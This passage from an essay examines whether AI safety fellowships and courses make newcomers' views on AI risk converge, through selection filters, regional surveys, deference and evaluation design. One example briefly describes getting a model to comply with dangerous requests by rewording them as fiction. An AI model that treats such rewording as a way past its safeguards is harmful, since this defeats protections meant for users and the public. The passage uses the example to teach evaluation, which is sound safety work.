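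At the end of the fellowship, fellows can apply to continue for six months or more. MATS bases its decision on the mentor's evaluation and a review of the proposed research. It accepts about 80 per cent of these applications, and Pivotal about 90 per cent, so few applicants lose their funding for choosing an unwelcome topic. But those who apply expect their mentor's support, and a fellow who had fallen out with her mentor over the direction of the work might not apply.

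Employers rely on mentors as well. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a forum post, explains that senior researchers can supervise only a few people, so organisations look for recruits who need little help. According to the post, the best evidence that a recruit will need little help is having worked directly with someone whose judgement the employer trusts. References also matter in fellowship selection. The unsigned overview found that applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation were more likely to be selected than those with any other kind of referee. However, these references did little to improve predictions of mentors' later ratings beyond what the rest of the application provided. This suggests that knowing the right person does more to help an applicant get in than to identify good researchers.

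Alumni give a similar account. The unsigned analysis of a 2025 alumni survey covers 123 respondents, who chose to take part and were probably more successful than average. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A fellow who knows that her next job depends on one senior person's opinion has a reason to keep some disagreements to herself, though she may still hold them.

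### Pivotal's move to London

Pivotal moved its fellowship, though not the whole organisation, from Switzerland to London. When a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked about the move, Pivotal's staff said the main reason was that Switzerland had only a small network of people working on global catastrophic risks. They wanted fellows to have the richer intellectual environment of London, especially at the London Initiative for Safe AI, the shared office where the fellowship now takes place.

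The staff had also learned from running fellowships outside the hubs that fellowships alone aren't a good way to build a new hub. A fellowship is seasonal, and when it ends there is little to keep people in the city. The staff still saw significant value in diversification, so they were considering other projects outside the established hubs. The reader found the explanation sensible.

Access to mentors played little part in the decision to move, because the staff expected most meetings with mentors to take place online in either country. The move probably changed whom fellows met informally but left their mentors' influence much the same. If the London fellows' projects and opinions turned out to be more alike than those of the Swiss fellows, the office and the city would be the most likely causes. A fair comparison would have to allow for Pivotal's switch to mentor-first applications and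 for differences between the people who apply to London and those who applied to Switzerland.

The programme's staff weren't trying to make fellows agree, though a sceptic could cite the move as an example of the hubs absorbing a programme whose own staff saw the value of being elsewhere. The problem the staff described would affect any city without an established field. A summer programme in Buenos Aires might train twenty good researchers and then lose most of them because nobody there could employ them in September. Keeping them would require permanent jobs, which fellowships don't supply by themselves.

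### Why fellows might stay different

If mentors disagree with one another, fellows who copy them will end up disagreeing too. MATS's summer 2026 streams ranged from agent foundations to interpretability to control, which aims to keep people safe even if a model is working against them. Kidd says MATS includes some mentors as "diversity picks", though he doesn't say how many. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, or 1.7 fellows per mentor, and the ratio fell to 1.2 a year later.

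The division among agendas is uneven, however. Applicants could choose several tracks, and of the 126 people offered places in summer 2026, 107 had chosen the empirical track, 36 theory, 20 technical governance, 17 policy and strategy, and 6 compute infrastructure. Three quarters of all applicants had chosen the empirical track, compared with 85 per cent of those who got an offer, so selection strengthened an existing preference. Some mentors also have far more influence than others. Neel Nanda, whose team's change of direction at Google DeepMind was discussed in the last section, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, while MATS counts just over 500 researchers since 2021.

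Most of the organisations that MATS names as sources of mentors are in the hubs, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and Google DeepMind. Disagreement among mentors therefore does little to bring in views that the hubs lack.

Programmes also look for people with unusual backgrounds. In advertising its winter 2027 round, MATS says it wants talent that traditional routes might overlook. Pivotal's *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* describes fellows ranging from an 18-year-old undergraduate to a software engineer with 20 years' experience. ERA's biographies of its fellows are the best evidence that programmes do admit such people. Its winter 2026 fellows included a physicist who had spent a decade as an investigative journalist in places such as Venezuela and Iraq, a practising doctor with a doctorate in neuroscience, a lawyer who had worked in public defence and housing,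 and a former adviser to Malaysia's economy minister.

People like these may well notice problems that a computer scientist would miss. But at least ten of the 26 had already worked or trained with an AI safety group, fellowship or organisation. One had been through both SPAR and AI Safety Camp, another through ARENA, and a third through MARS, a Cambridge programme. ERA was a later step into the field for these ten, so earlier groups could already have influenced how they think.

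The biographies mention universities and employers but not nationalities. *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, from the same unsigned set, covers the gender and race of MATS applicants, but these don't establish nationality either. A fellow with a Cambridge degree may have grown up in Lagos, and one whose parents came from India may never have lived outside California.

Some fellows go home and start something, which could spread the field even if they return with hub views. About 10 per cent of MATS alumni have co-founded organisations or research teams, and MATS lists more than 30 of these. One of the best known, Apollo Research, is in London. Aditya Mehta was already working to make Singapore the world's third AI safety hub while he was a fellow at ERA, so he isn't an example of a fellow who went home with a new plan.

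Figures on fellows' careers are easier to find than figures on where they live. MATS says that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but this figure doesn't show where they live. In 2024, MATS had 36 fellows in its extension phase, some in London, some in Berkeley and some working remotely. Extension fellows work mainly from the two MATS offices, so going home is possible but isn't usual.

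Remote programmes don't require fellows to move. SPAR has 300 participants, two and a half times as many as MATS took in summer 2026, and someone in Jakarta can take part without giving up her flat or leaving her friends. If sharing an office is what makes fellows think alike, SPAR should have a much weaker effect than MATS. But SPAR fellows still apply to a selective programme and work on a project with a mentor, so if the mentor's choices matter most, the effect should be nearly as strong. Comparing the two programmes could help separate these explanations, although MATS picks fewer people and pays them, so its fellows would differ from SPAR's in other ways too.

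### Topic and belief

The programmes' own descriptions of how they work are fairly good evidence that fellowships influence what people work on. A fellow spends about three months on a problem that her mentor proposed or approved. She usually leaves with a paper or report on it, which is her main qualification when she looks for work. In summer 2026, MATS noted that people from its joint stream with Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI often later joined one of those organisations.

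Pressure to finish something also affects the choice. One MATS mentor who looked at the posters at the end of a recent round thought a large majority of the projects were fairly shallow. He saw a conflict between mentors who want fellows to think carefully and fellows whose careers benefit most from a result they can show. To an applicant who was new to AI, most mentors seemed to want to test a specific hypothesis, and few seemed to have room for someone who simply wanted to think about intelligence. A fellowship could therefore narrow the range of problems people work on without changing anyone's mind about AI.

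Evidence on belief is much weaker, and some of it goes against the sceptic. In 2025, one critic inside the field complained that MATS was recruiting people who didn't seem to care deeply about existential risk, which is almost the reverse of a complaint about indoctrination. Kidd rejected a claim that half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk. But he agreed that a growing number of mentors cared mainly about research ability, and said that few fellows had attended the strategy workshops and reading groups MATS had tried. If that is typical, a fellow may spend a summer improving a test for deception without her mentor knowing or minding what she thinks about existential risk.

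She could still absorb opinions from housemates and colleagues. Finding out would require comparing fellows with similar people who didn't take part, and the programmes don't publish such comparisons even for careers. Thomas-Walters, a professional programme evaluator who is new to AI safety, audited 17 of them and found that none had published a comparison group or followed up the applicants it rejected. She points out that 30 per cent of MATS alumni in one survey would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might have entered the field anyway, in which case their careers would show how well MATS selects applicants.

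Thomas-Walters suggests comparing the applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed. The two groups are probably much alike, because early judgements of promise are unreliable. She cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers, in which the two who later did best were rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". She has careers in mind, but the same method would work for beliefs. MATS already has a score for how each applicant ranked the risks of AI, and a year later it could ask again, both the 126 people it made offers to and the 63 on its waiting list.

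If both groups had moved towards the reference ordering by the same amount, the summer in Berkeley would explain little of the change. Movement among the fellows alone would count as convergence. Assuming everyone answered and scores varied about as much as they did the first time, the comparison could reliably detect a difference of about nine points out of 100. Detecting a smaller effect would require several programmes to pool their results.

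## Who joins from outside the hubs

Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place can't show the effect of anything that happened before they applied. Both groups had heard of the programme, could write an application in English and thought AI safety was worth spending a summer on. Most suitable people in most countries never apply. If those who do are unusually likely to hold the views common in the hubs already, the field can end up with very similar people even when they come from very different countries.

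### How filters change who arrives

A selection effect on views is the share of entrants who held hub views before they entered, minus the share who hold them among everyone in the same place who could do the research well. It doesn't depend on how many people a programme turns away. A programme that picked one in a thousand of these people at random would be extremely hard to get into but would have no selection effect.

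People drop out at three stages, which decide who hears about the field and applies, who gets in, and who stays. At any of these stages, suppose that H people hold hub views and N don't, and that a fraction h of the holders and a fraction n of the others get through. Those who remain include hH holders and nN others, so

Odds of holding hub views after the filter = (H/N) × (h/n)

The filter multiplies the odds by h/n. If h and n are equal, the mix of views stays the same.

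A visa requirement can favour people with strong beliefs about AI, even though it doesn't test for them. Someone who is already convinced that AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to fill in the forms, pay the fee and wait, while a curious sceptic may take a job at home instead. This effect is probably larger when the visa is harder or more expensive to get.

An example with invented numbers shows what repeated filtering can do. Countries A and B each have 50,000 suitable people. In A, 30 per cent already hold hub views, and in B 10 per cent do. An introductory course attracts and keeps 40 per cent of the people with hub views but only 2 per cent of the others, so in each country the odds that a participant holds hub views are 20 times the odds in the original pool. A fellowship then takes people from the course at the same two rates.

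| | Country A: with hub views / without | Share with hub views | Country B: with hub views / without | Share with hub views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable people | 15,000 / 35,000 | 30% | 5,000 / 45,000 | 10% |
| After the course | 6,000 / 700 | 90% | 2,000 / 900 | 69% |
| After the fellowship | 2,400 / 14 | 99% | 800 / 18 | 98% |

Nobody has changed their mind, yet someone who met only the fellows could hardly tell the two countries apart. The course alone would not have had this result. The gap between the countries is 20 percentage points at the start and 21 after the course, and it closes only when the fellowship brings both shares close to 100 per cent. Country B still sends dissenters at nearly four times the rate of country A, but they are only about one in 45 of its fellows, so a typical summer group might not include any.

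A factor of 20 is probably too high for a single real filter. In the unsigned analysis of MATS applicants described in the last section, mentors listed the applicants with the most orthodox ranking of AI risks about four times as often as those with the least orthodox ranking. If both filters in the example multiplied the odds by four, 87 per cent of country A's fellows and 64 per cent of country B's would hold hub views, a difference that anyone who talked to both groups would notice.

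However, the entry route has more than two steps, and the effects of small preferences multiply. Ten filters that each favoured hub views by a factor of only 1.8 would also produce 99 and 98 per cent. A newcomer could easily pass through ten filters, since she has to hear about the course, sign up, finish it, find a project, apply for a fellowship and so on.

A filter often has less effect on the people who are left than it would have had on the original crowd, so this multiplication can overstate the combined effect. If everyone who applies for a fellowship already reads LessWrong, a mentor's preference for LessWrong readers doesn't narrow the group any further.

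### Whether researchers differ by region to begin with

Countries A and B had different mixes of opinion before any selection took place. If suitable people everywhere had the same mix, recruits from different countries would resemble one another even without a filter. The best evidence on whether opinions differ between countries comes from surveys of machine learning researchers, who have many of the skills that AI safety organisations look for.

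*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a 2016 survey in which 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Taken together, those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave this an even chance of happening within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. The gap was slightly wider between China (28 years) and the United States (76 years), the two countries with the most respondents.

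After allowing for gender, seniority, citations and the wording of the question, Grace and colleagues found that North American graduates still gave nearly three times as many years as Asian graduates. The gap also doesn't seem to come from who chose to answer. Asian graduates made up 30.5 per cent of respondents and 34.3 per cent of a sample of people who had ignored the invitation, a difference small enough to be chance.

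How much the forecasts differed by region depended on the question. Asian and North American graduates both expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in about ten years. For AI researchers' own jobs, European graduates gave the shortest estimate, 80 years, compared with 109 for Asian graduates and 124 for North Americans.

"Region" in these figures means where someone earned their first degree, and many of the Asian graduates were studying or working outside Asia by 2016. We might expect a smaller gap if moving to California quickly brought people's forecasts into line with their colleagues'. But the published figures don't separate those who moved from those who stayed, so people still in Asia could account for most of the gap.

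Ten years on, the forecasts are mainly of historical interest. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put the same question to a much larger group in autumn 2023. People educated in Asia still expected the milestone sooner, but the gap was now 11 years. The two gaps are not quite comparable, because the 2016 figure compares Asia with North America alone and the 2023 figure compares it with all other regions combined. Researchers as a whole had also brought their forecast forward from 2061 to 2047, which leaves less room for a gap of several decades.

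In the 2023 survey, views on danger also differed by region. Asian graduates gave a median 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control, while North American and European graduates gave 5 per cent. Yet Asian graduates were slightly more hopeful on a separate question about the overall effect of human-level AI. Their median probability for an "extremely good" outcome was 15 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for North Americans, and both groups gave 5 per cent to an "extremely bad" one.

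Grace and colleagues emphasized how similar the regions' answers were, and took this as robust evidence that most AI researchers see a real risk of catastrophe. That is a fair reading of the medians. The similarity also suggests that recruiting machine learning researchers from more continents will not by itself bring in very different views of the risk. Only 15 per cent of the people contacted took part, but Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates, as they report in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

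The latest survey in the series came out in September 2026, but its 1,580 respondents answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, their combined forecast for human-level AI had moved to 2042, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or lasting disempowerment had risen to 10 per cent, the figure Asian graduates alone had given a year earlier. Neither Portfolio nor the summary on AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* breaks the results down by region, so they don't show whether the gap has closed.

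These surveys contain little information about Lucía's part of the world. In 2016, South America, Africa, the Middle East and Oceania had so few respondents that Grace and colleagues had to combine them into one group for the main comparison. "Asia" is also a very broad category, and a researcher trained in Beijing may have little in common with one trained in Bangalore.

If hub views include taking catastrophe seriously, Asian graduates were the machine learning researchers closest to those views in 2023, which a sceptic might not expect. A selection process that favoured worried people would then admit a larger share of Asian graduates than of other researchers.

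Yet established experts on AI risk seem to live mostly in the West. Of the 211 participants in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* whose region is recorded, 79 per cent were in North America or Europe. Seventeen were in Asia, three in Latin America or the Caribbean and two in Africa. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 specialists in AI safety and ethics, recruited mainly through an international conference, and 91 per cent of them were in North America or Europe.

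Both samples depend on whom the organisers knew to invite, and they count people by where they live, not where they grew up. Even so, language, money and contacts are more likely explanations for such low numbers than a lack of concern about AI among Asian researchers.

### Who hears about it and applies

Many people entered AI safety through effective altruism, so the locations of the movement's members roughly indicate where people are likely to hear about the field from someone they know.

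Elsey and Moss found in *EA Survey 2024* that 34.4 per cent of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5 per cent in Britain, 32 per cent elsewhere in Europe and 20 per cent in the rest of the world. In reply to a reader, they said about 7 per cent lived in low- and middle-income countries, about half of them in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines. Africa, the Middle East and South East Asia had few respondents or none.

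Only 12.4 per cent of respondents lived in London or the Bay Area, and most of the rest also lived in rich countries. A recruit from outside the hubs is far more likely to come from Chicago or Amsterdam than from Lagos. People who talk about the field's international growth can easily miss this, because both kinds of recruit count as outsiders.

Language is part of the reason. Most writing about effective altruism is in English, and Elsey and Moss suggest that English-speaking countries therefore took up the ideas first. Four of the five countries with the oldest members on average were mainly English-speaking, and many of their members had also been involved for longer. The AI safety courses and camps described earlier also use English. Many good engineers in São Paulo read technical documentation in English every day but would find it tiring to spend two hours arguing in it about whether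 a model is deceiving its users.

Requiring English can affect which views participants hold as well as how many people join. The people most comfortable in English are more likely than others in their country to have studied abroad or to follow American debates about technology. Some of them will have encountered views common in the hubs before a course accepts them.

Free time matters in a similar way. An online course may cost nothing, but it takes several evenings over some weeks. A parent with two jobs can't spare that time, whatever she thinks about AI. Among people who could just about find the time, those already worried about AI are more likely to make the effort.

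People can select themselves strongly by belief when nobody vets them. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, survey organisers asked audience members how likely AI was to cause extinction or severe disempowerment. The median answer fell in the range of 40 to 60 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), compared with a median of 5 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

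Part of that difference may come from the wording of the question, the answer options or the two years of AI progress between the surveys. The two groups also differed in more than their willingness to attend. But an event about AI risk is likely to attract people who are already alarmed, and BlueDot Impact's advertising probably does too. Even if a course organiser in Nairobi accepted every applicant, the class could still be full of people who already agreed with what the course teaches.

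Researchers who have already thought more about AI risk also tend to be more concerned about it. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, those who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction risk of 9 per cent, and those who had thought little gave 5 per cent. Thinking about the arguments may have raised the estimate, but people may also think more about a subject because it already worries them, as Grace and colleagues say about a related comparison.

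### The appeal to future generations in Brazil

How organisers present the subject also affects who comes back for a second meeting. An organiser of Condor Camp, a programme that looked for Brazilian students who might work on catastrophic risks, described this in 2023, drawing on a year of work in Brazil and conversations with dozens of people running similar projects in low- and middle-income countries.

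Until late 2022, by his account, most of these projects presented AI safety through longtermism, the view that protecting people who will live in the far future is a moral priority. They discussed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war and asked students to think about the enormous number of people yet to be born. Many organisers felt uncomfortable making this argument in countries where poverty and poor health care were so visible, and some avoided it by talking about other causes.

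He thought it worked better to connect unlikely disasters to familiar problems. Everyone in Brazil had seen COVID close schools, overwhelm hospitals and damage the economy, so an organiser could start there and ask what a worse shock would do. This gave people who cared about schools but not about the far future a reason to stay.

The appeal to future generations probably made h/n larger, because students who already liked that way of thinking stayed and those who found it remote or offensive left. The course also lost whatever those who left knew about hospitals or schools. A different introduction could have kept some of them without lowering the technical standard.

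The organiser had also heard of professors and other experts in Brazil, India and Mexico warning newcomers that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult and lacked rigour. Because of these warnings, some students gave up and some projects reached fewer people. Many of the warnings came during the scandals of late 2022 and early 2023, after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism.

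A student who joined anyway had to trust strangers on the internet over professors she knew. She might have checked the arguments herself and found the professors wrong, or she might have found the strangers more impressive. In the second case, the warnings selected for students who defer to distant authorities. The organiser's account is anecdotal and he called it rough, so it doesn't show which kind of student was more common.

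The public mood changed in spring 2023, after ChatGPT and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The organiser found it much easier to discuss even extreme risks, and projects were separating AI safety from effective altruism. So the filter he described may now be weaker. People who come to AI safety through the news might also hold a wider range of political and moral views than those who came through philosophy about future generations.

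### Who gets in

At the second stage, when admissions staff and mentors choose among the applicants, distance adds some difficulties. Applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation did better in the MATS analysis, and such referees are easier to find in Berkeley than in Accra. In-person programmes also require participants to have permission to enter Britain or the United States for the summer. A mentor with one place left and two equally good applicants may prefer the one who is certain to arrive on time.

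Remote work removes the visa problem but not the need for income. Without a stipend from SPAR, Lucía would have to fit the work around her job or live on savings. A student whose family depends on her wages might not be able to do either.

People who start local groups face a less formal kind of admission. The Condor Camp organiser advised them to start small, for example by teaching a few colleagues, and to get feedback early from more experienced people in the field. The organiser said they should approach government officials or other influential figures only after they had built a record and received good feedback from those people.

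He had sensible reasons for this advice. If the first group to brief a ministry on AI safety is badly prepared, officials may refuse to listen to the next one. He also noted that organisers in many countries aren't used to showing unfinished work to strangers and may overestimate the risk of asking for criticism. Someone who waits until the project is complete may learn of a serious flaw only after months of wasted work.

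In a country with no established AI safety field, most of the experienced advisers will be in the hubs or trained there. They can spot a project that is likely to cause embarrassment, but they may also discourage one that seems strange only because they don't know the country, such as a study of how AI would affect a local patronage network. An organiser could reduce this risk by asking for comments from a local economist or civil servant as well as from a researcher in Berkeley.

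### Who can afford to stay

Entering the field is easier than making a living in it. The Condor Camp organiser wrote that young people in poorer countries more often have to help with family bills, and that many feel they'll have only a few chances at a good career. Taking a short grant with no promise of renewal may be irresponsible for someone whose parents rely on her, even though it is a reasonable risk for someone who can move back in with prosperous parents.

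After FTX collapsed, grants became scarcer, and he thought experimental projects suffered most, including many in low- and middle-income countries. Some received money months later, but by then people had found other work or no longer wanted the uncertainty. Those who stayed were probably richer, more stubborn or more convinced that AI was dangerous. Only conviction is obviously connected to hub views, but wealth can also limit the range of experience in a group. If all the Brazilians who stay come from well-off families in São Paulo, their colleagues abroad will hear very little about how AI affects the rest of Brazil.

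Some people who leave AI safety still work on AI. The organiser had met people from poorer countries who were persuaded by the safety arguments, emigrated to learn more through fellowships, and ended up at AI companies, where they worked on making models more capable. He admitted that the line between safety work and this kind of work is often unclear. A job at such a company obviously appeals to someone who needs a secure salary, but AI safety loses a person it helped to train when they take one.

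Others stay in the field but move closer to a hub. In 2024, Elsey and Moss asked respondents for the first time where they came from as well as where they lived. In Britain, 34.1 per cent had come from another country, compared with 12.4 per cent in the United States. Switzerland had the highest share, at 62 per cent, and most of these migrants came from Germany and France. Counting people by where they live would therefore miss a good deal of the variety of origin in London, and would leave people who had moved away out of the count for their home countries.

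### Whether distance attracts independent minds

All these filters could also weaken the sceptic's argument. A student in Berkeley can drift into AI safety because her friends do it. A student in a city where nobody works on the subject would have to find it herself, keep reading without encouragement and perhaps ignore a professor who thinks it is nonsense. People willing to do that may be more independent than average, and they may keep disagreeing with colleagues after they join the field.

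Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in five suitable people habitually checks arguments personally before accepting them. If such people are three times as likely as others to join from far away, they will make up 43 per cent of distant recruits. Many of them may still hold hub views because they examined the arguments and found them convincing. Their agreement would be better evidence for those views than the agreement of people who picked them up from friends.

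Independent thinking could also keep people out of the field. Some will examine the arguments for catastrophic risk, find them weak and never apply. Surveys of the field's members would then miss the people most likely to disagree with it, and the independent thinkers who did join would be those who found the arguments convincing.

Among the effective altruists surveyed by Elsey and Moss, who were not all AI safety researchers, 25 per cent of respondents outside Europe and the United States described themselves as highly engaged. That is about the same as the 24 per cent in the United States and well below the 41 per cent in Britain. If joining from a distance took unusual determination, we might expect a higher share far from the main centres. But engagement is not the same as independence, and it is easier to be highly engaged in a country with jobs and events.

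Many distant members belong to a local group. In many countries between 40 and 80 per cent of survey respondents did, compared with only about a quarter in Britain and a fifth in the United States. Some of this difference may reflect group leaders encouraging their members to fill in the survey. But where one group is almost the only way in, its leader's reading list could influence a newcomer more than any single list would in Berkeley, where she would meet dozens of people with their own favourite texts.

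Members in different countries have similar priorities. Elsey and Moss compared how highly people rated AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other existential risks with how highly they rated global poverty and mental health. The results varied little among the countries with the most respondents. Respondents in Britain leaned more towards existential risks than those in the United States, but the difference was only about a fifth of the typical spread of opinion within either country.

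Selection, convergence or similar opinions from the start could each explain this. The comparison also mostly covers rich countries, because the poorer ones had too few respondents to compare separately.

A better test would be to ask people entering AI safety from Asia, Europe and North America when they expect human-level AI, and sort their answers by where they took their first degree. In 2023, machine learning researchers from these regions differed by 11 years on that question. If newcomers to AI safety from the same regions gave the same date, the process of entering the field must have either selected people who already agreed or changed their minds. If the gap remained, newcomers would have kept at least one regional difference that the sceptic expects them to lose.

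## Whether entrants come to share hub views

Newcomers may also change their minds after they enter the field. Convergence is the part of that change that brings them closer to hub views. To measure it on any question, researchers need a newcomer's answer before entry, her answer some time later, and the answer she would have given at that later time if she had never entered. Nobody can observe the last answer, so researchers have to estimate it from similar people who did not enter the field.

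Suppose that before her course Lucía expects AI to be able to do most office work by 2045, while a typical hub researcher expects this by 2032. A year later her estimate is 2036, nine years closer to the hub's. But if similar engineers who took no course moved from 2045 to 2041 over the same year, because they and Lucía all read the same news, then entering the field accounts for only five of those nine years.

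Even those five years wouldn't show that anything had gone wrong. People who study a subject ought to change their minds about it sometimes, so it matters why she changed hers.

### Four causes of convergence

The most welcome cause of entrants adopting hub views is that they learn good reasons for them. Lucía arrives at her fellowship believing that a model is safe if it refuses dangerous requests. Her mentor shows her that the model often complies when she rewords a request as fiction. The same trick works on three other models she tries, and she changes her mind. Her new view depends on the evidence if she would have kept her old one had the trick failed.

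Deference means adopting a view because respected people hold it, without assessing the reasons for it. For example, Lucía's mentor thinks AI will do most research by 2030, and she starts giving the same date because he has studied the question for ten years. To test for deference, someone could tell her that he now says 2040, without explaining why. If her date moves too, she was deferring. That may be sensible, as taking a doctor's advice usually is.

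Social pressure can change what people say without changing what they think. If everyone at Lucía's lunch table calls a paper nonsense, she might nod even though she thinks it is right. In a secret ballot, she would give her real view. This kind of false agreement may help explain why the alignment researchers in the AE Studio survey misjudged what their colleagues believed.

Career incentives mainly affect which problem an entrant chooses. Lucía would like to study how safeguards fail in Rioplatense Spanish, but most of the jobs she sees are in testing models for deception, so she proposes a project on deception. Offering her three years' salary whatever she works on would test whether the job market drove that choice. If she then goes back to safeguards, she chose deception because of the job market, and her beliefs about AI may not have changed.

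Real cases mix causes such as learning and deference. Geoffrey Irving came to regard the classic arguments as roughly sound after months of talking to Paul Christiano. He may have learned a good deal and deferred a little, and he might find it hard to say how much he did of each.

### How much another person's agreement adds

Agreement is evidence for a claim only if the person would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

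P(she agrees, if the claim is true) / P(she agrees, if the claim is false)

Suppose again that a person who checks for herself is right four times in five, so the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If she just repeats her mentor's answer, the ratio is 1 and her agreement adds no evidence to his, as with the two groups who had read the same essay.

Now suppose she checks the claim herself, but when she disagrees, social pressure makes her pretend to agree half the time. If the claim is true, she says she agrees with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. If it is false, she says so with probability 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The ratio falls to 1.5, so it would take between three and four such agreements to provide as much evidence as one honest one.

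Open disagreement is equally strong evidence with or without this kind of pressure. A fellow under pressure dissents with probability 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, so her dissent still lowers the odds that the claim is true by a factor of four. A mentor who hears nine fellows agree and one object should therefore give the agreement less weight and consider the objection carefully.

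When people come to agree through learning, their agreement is fully informative only if they looked at different evidence. Ten careful fellows who all rely on the same faulty study will make the same mistake, even if none of them deferred to anyone. Career incentives don't make agreement about facts less informative, as long as people can still say what they think. But if forty fellows work on deception because that is where the jobs are, their number isn't evidence that deception is the most important problem.

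### Cremer on deference, and her critics

Carla Zoe Cremer's *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists* (2020) described how deference could take hold in effective altruism, the movement through which many people enter AI safety. She drew on her experience in the movement from 2015 to 2020. Its organisations like to hire "value-aligned" people, a term she often encountered but never found clearly defined. She accepted that people who share assumptions work together quickly, but worried that such a group gradually loses the members who would notice its mistakes.

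In her account, the problem starts with admiration for intelligence. When a leader's decision puzzles a junior member, either the leader is wrong or the junior member hasn't understood it. In a group that prizes cleverness, objecting may make the junior member look slow, so they say nothing and the leader hears too little criticism. Members also think it humble to adjust their views towards those of someone wiser. They welcome small disagreements, which reassure everyone that the group is open to criticism, but a person who disputes the fundamentals risks looking like an outsider who doesn't understand.

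One of Cremer's complaints was that people adjust their estimates of extreme events because other members have made extreme predictions. In an invented example, Ana thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 30 per cent, while Ben and Chloe each think it is 10 per cent. Ben respects Ana, so he moves halfway to her view, to 20. Chloe then averages Ana's 30, Ben's 20 and her own 10, and also says 20. An outsider who polls all three gets an average of 23 per cent, although their original opinions averaged 17. Ana's original opinion has two thirds of the weight in the new average because it also influenced Ben's and Chloe's answers.

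Cremer acknowledged that she had little data. She pointed out that 81 per cent of effective altruists in a 2019 survey favoured consequentialism, compared with 23 per cent of philosophers. Consequentialism is the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. She said the effective altruists might be right, but also suggested selection, shared reading and groupthink as possible explanations. One commenter replied that consequentialism naturally goes with a wish to do as much good as possible. This would explain the gap by selection alone, so the figure is weak evidence about whether members change their minds after joining.

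Another commenter thought that deference was much more common among people on the edge of the movement, and that those doing the research were more sceptical. A third said they relied on others' judgement when short of time and looked into more questions themselves when they had longer. If these two are typical, Lucía would defer most during her first course and less as she became a researcher. A survey on the last day of the course would then overstate its lasting effect on her views.

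Some commenters defended respect for prominent people. One had seen pioneers treated with awe in machine learning and philosophy too. Cremer replied that she had never thought the habit unusual, only unsuited to a movement that hopes to act for all of humanity. The commenter then suggested that anyone who reports a respected person's belief should also give that person's reason for it. Listeners can then check the reason and may learn from it instead of just deferring.

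People cannot assess reasons that are kept secret. Cremer objected that people trusted private Google documents, circulating among leaders, to contain the justification for the movement's priorities. One commenter doubted that anybody did. A second had heard a fair number of remarks suggesting it, mostly about long documents on AI safety said to exist inside MIRI and OpenAI. The first commenter then agreed that people trusted MIRI's conclusions in this way and thought it bad, but had seen nothing similar with OpenAI. The second also reasonably defended some deference, arguing that if someone has written 200 pages on when advanced AI will arrive, their view on that question probably deserves a little extra weight.

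Cremer also wrote that other members had shared her worries with her but kept quiet in public because they feared losing respect or funding. Such social pressure and career incentives differ from deference because people who stay silent keep their own views, while those who defer give them up, at least for the moment. The group therefore contains more variety of thought than an observer can hear. But Cremer said that impressions like hers had led some people to leave the movement and others never to join, and the movement loses their views altogether.

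A later forum post, *What actually is “value-alignment”?*, argues that effective altruists usually use the term to mean agreement with a particular set of philosophical, political and methodological views, not just a dedication to doing good. If so, an employer who hires for value alignment is selecting for those views, and could easily mistake the resulting agreement for convergence.

### Why a before-and-after survey isn't enough

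Asking people the same questions at the start and end of a course can wrongly suggest that their views converged, even if everybody answers honestly, because some people drop out. Suppose 100 people start, and 40 of them already think AI could cause a catastrophe. Nobody changes their mind, but 32 of those 40 finish and only 22 of the other 60. The completion rate is 54 per cent, the same as ENAIS reported for recent rounds of its course. The share who think AI could cause a catastrophe rises from 40 per cent of those who started to 59 per cent of those who finished.

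An organiser can avoid this mistake by comparing each finisher's first and last answers. But this leaves out students who quit because the course put them off. A student who started out worried, found the arguments weak and left in the third week has changed her mind as much as any convert, but she won't be in the final survey.

Outside events can also change participants' views during a course. Between 2016 and 2023, machine learning researchers' combined forecast for human-level AI moved 14 years earlier, and no one attributes that shift to an introductory course. A class that runs during a month of alarming news may become much more worried regardless of its reading list.

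Lucía may also answer in ways she thinks will please her teachers. They care about AI risk and have taught her for free for weeks, and she may want a reference from one of them. She can work out which answers would make the course look successful. Anonymous forms make the reference less of a concern, but she may still want to please her teachers out of gratitude.

Finally, she may come to interpret the question differently. If she takes "artificial general intelligence" to mean a conscious robot in the first week and software that can do most jobs in the last, she may move her forecast twenty years earlier without expecting anything different to happen.

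### Designs that could separate the causes

A course with more suitable applicants than places could admit them by lottery. The admitted and rejected groups would then be alike on average, even in ways nobody had thought to measure. A year later, the organisers would ask everyone the same questions, including those who had dropped out or been rejected. News during the year would affect both groups equally, so it would not explain a difference in their answers.

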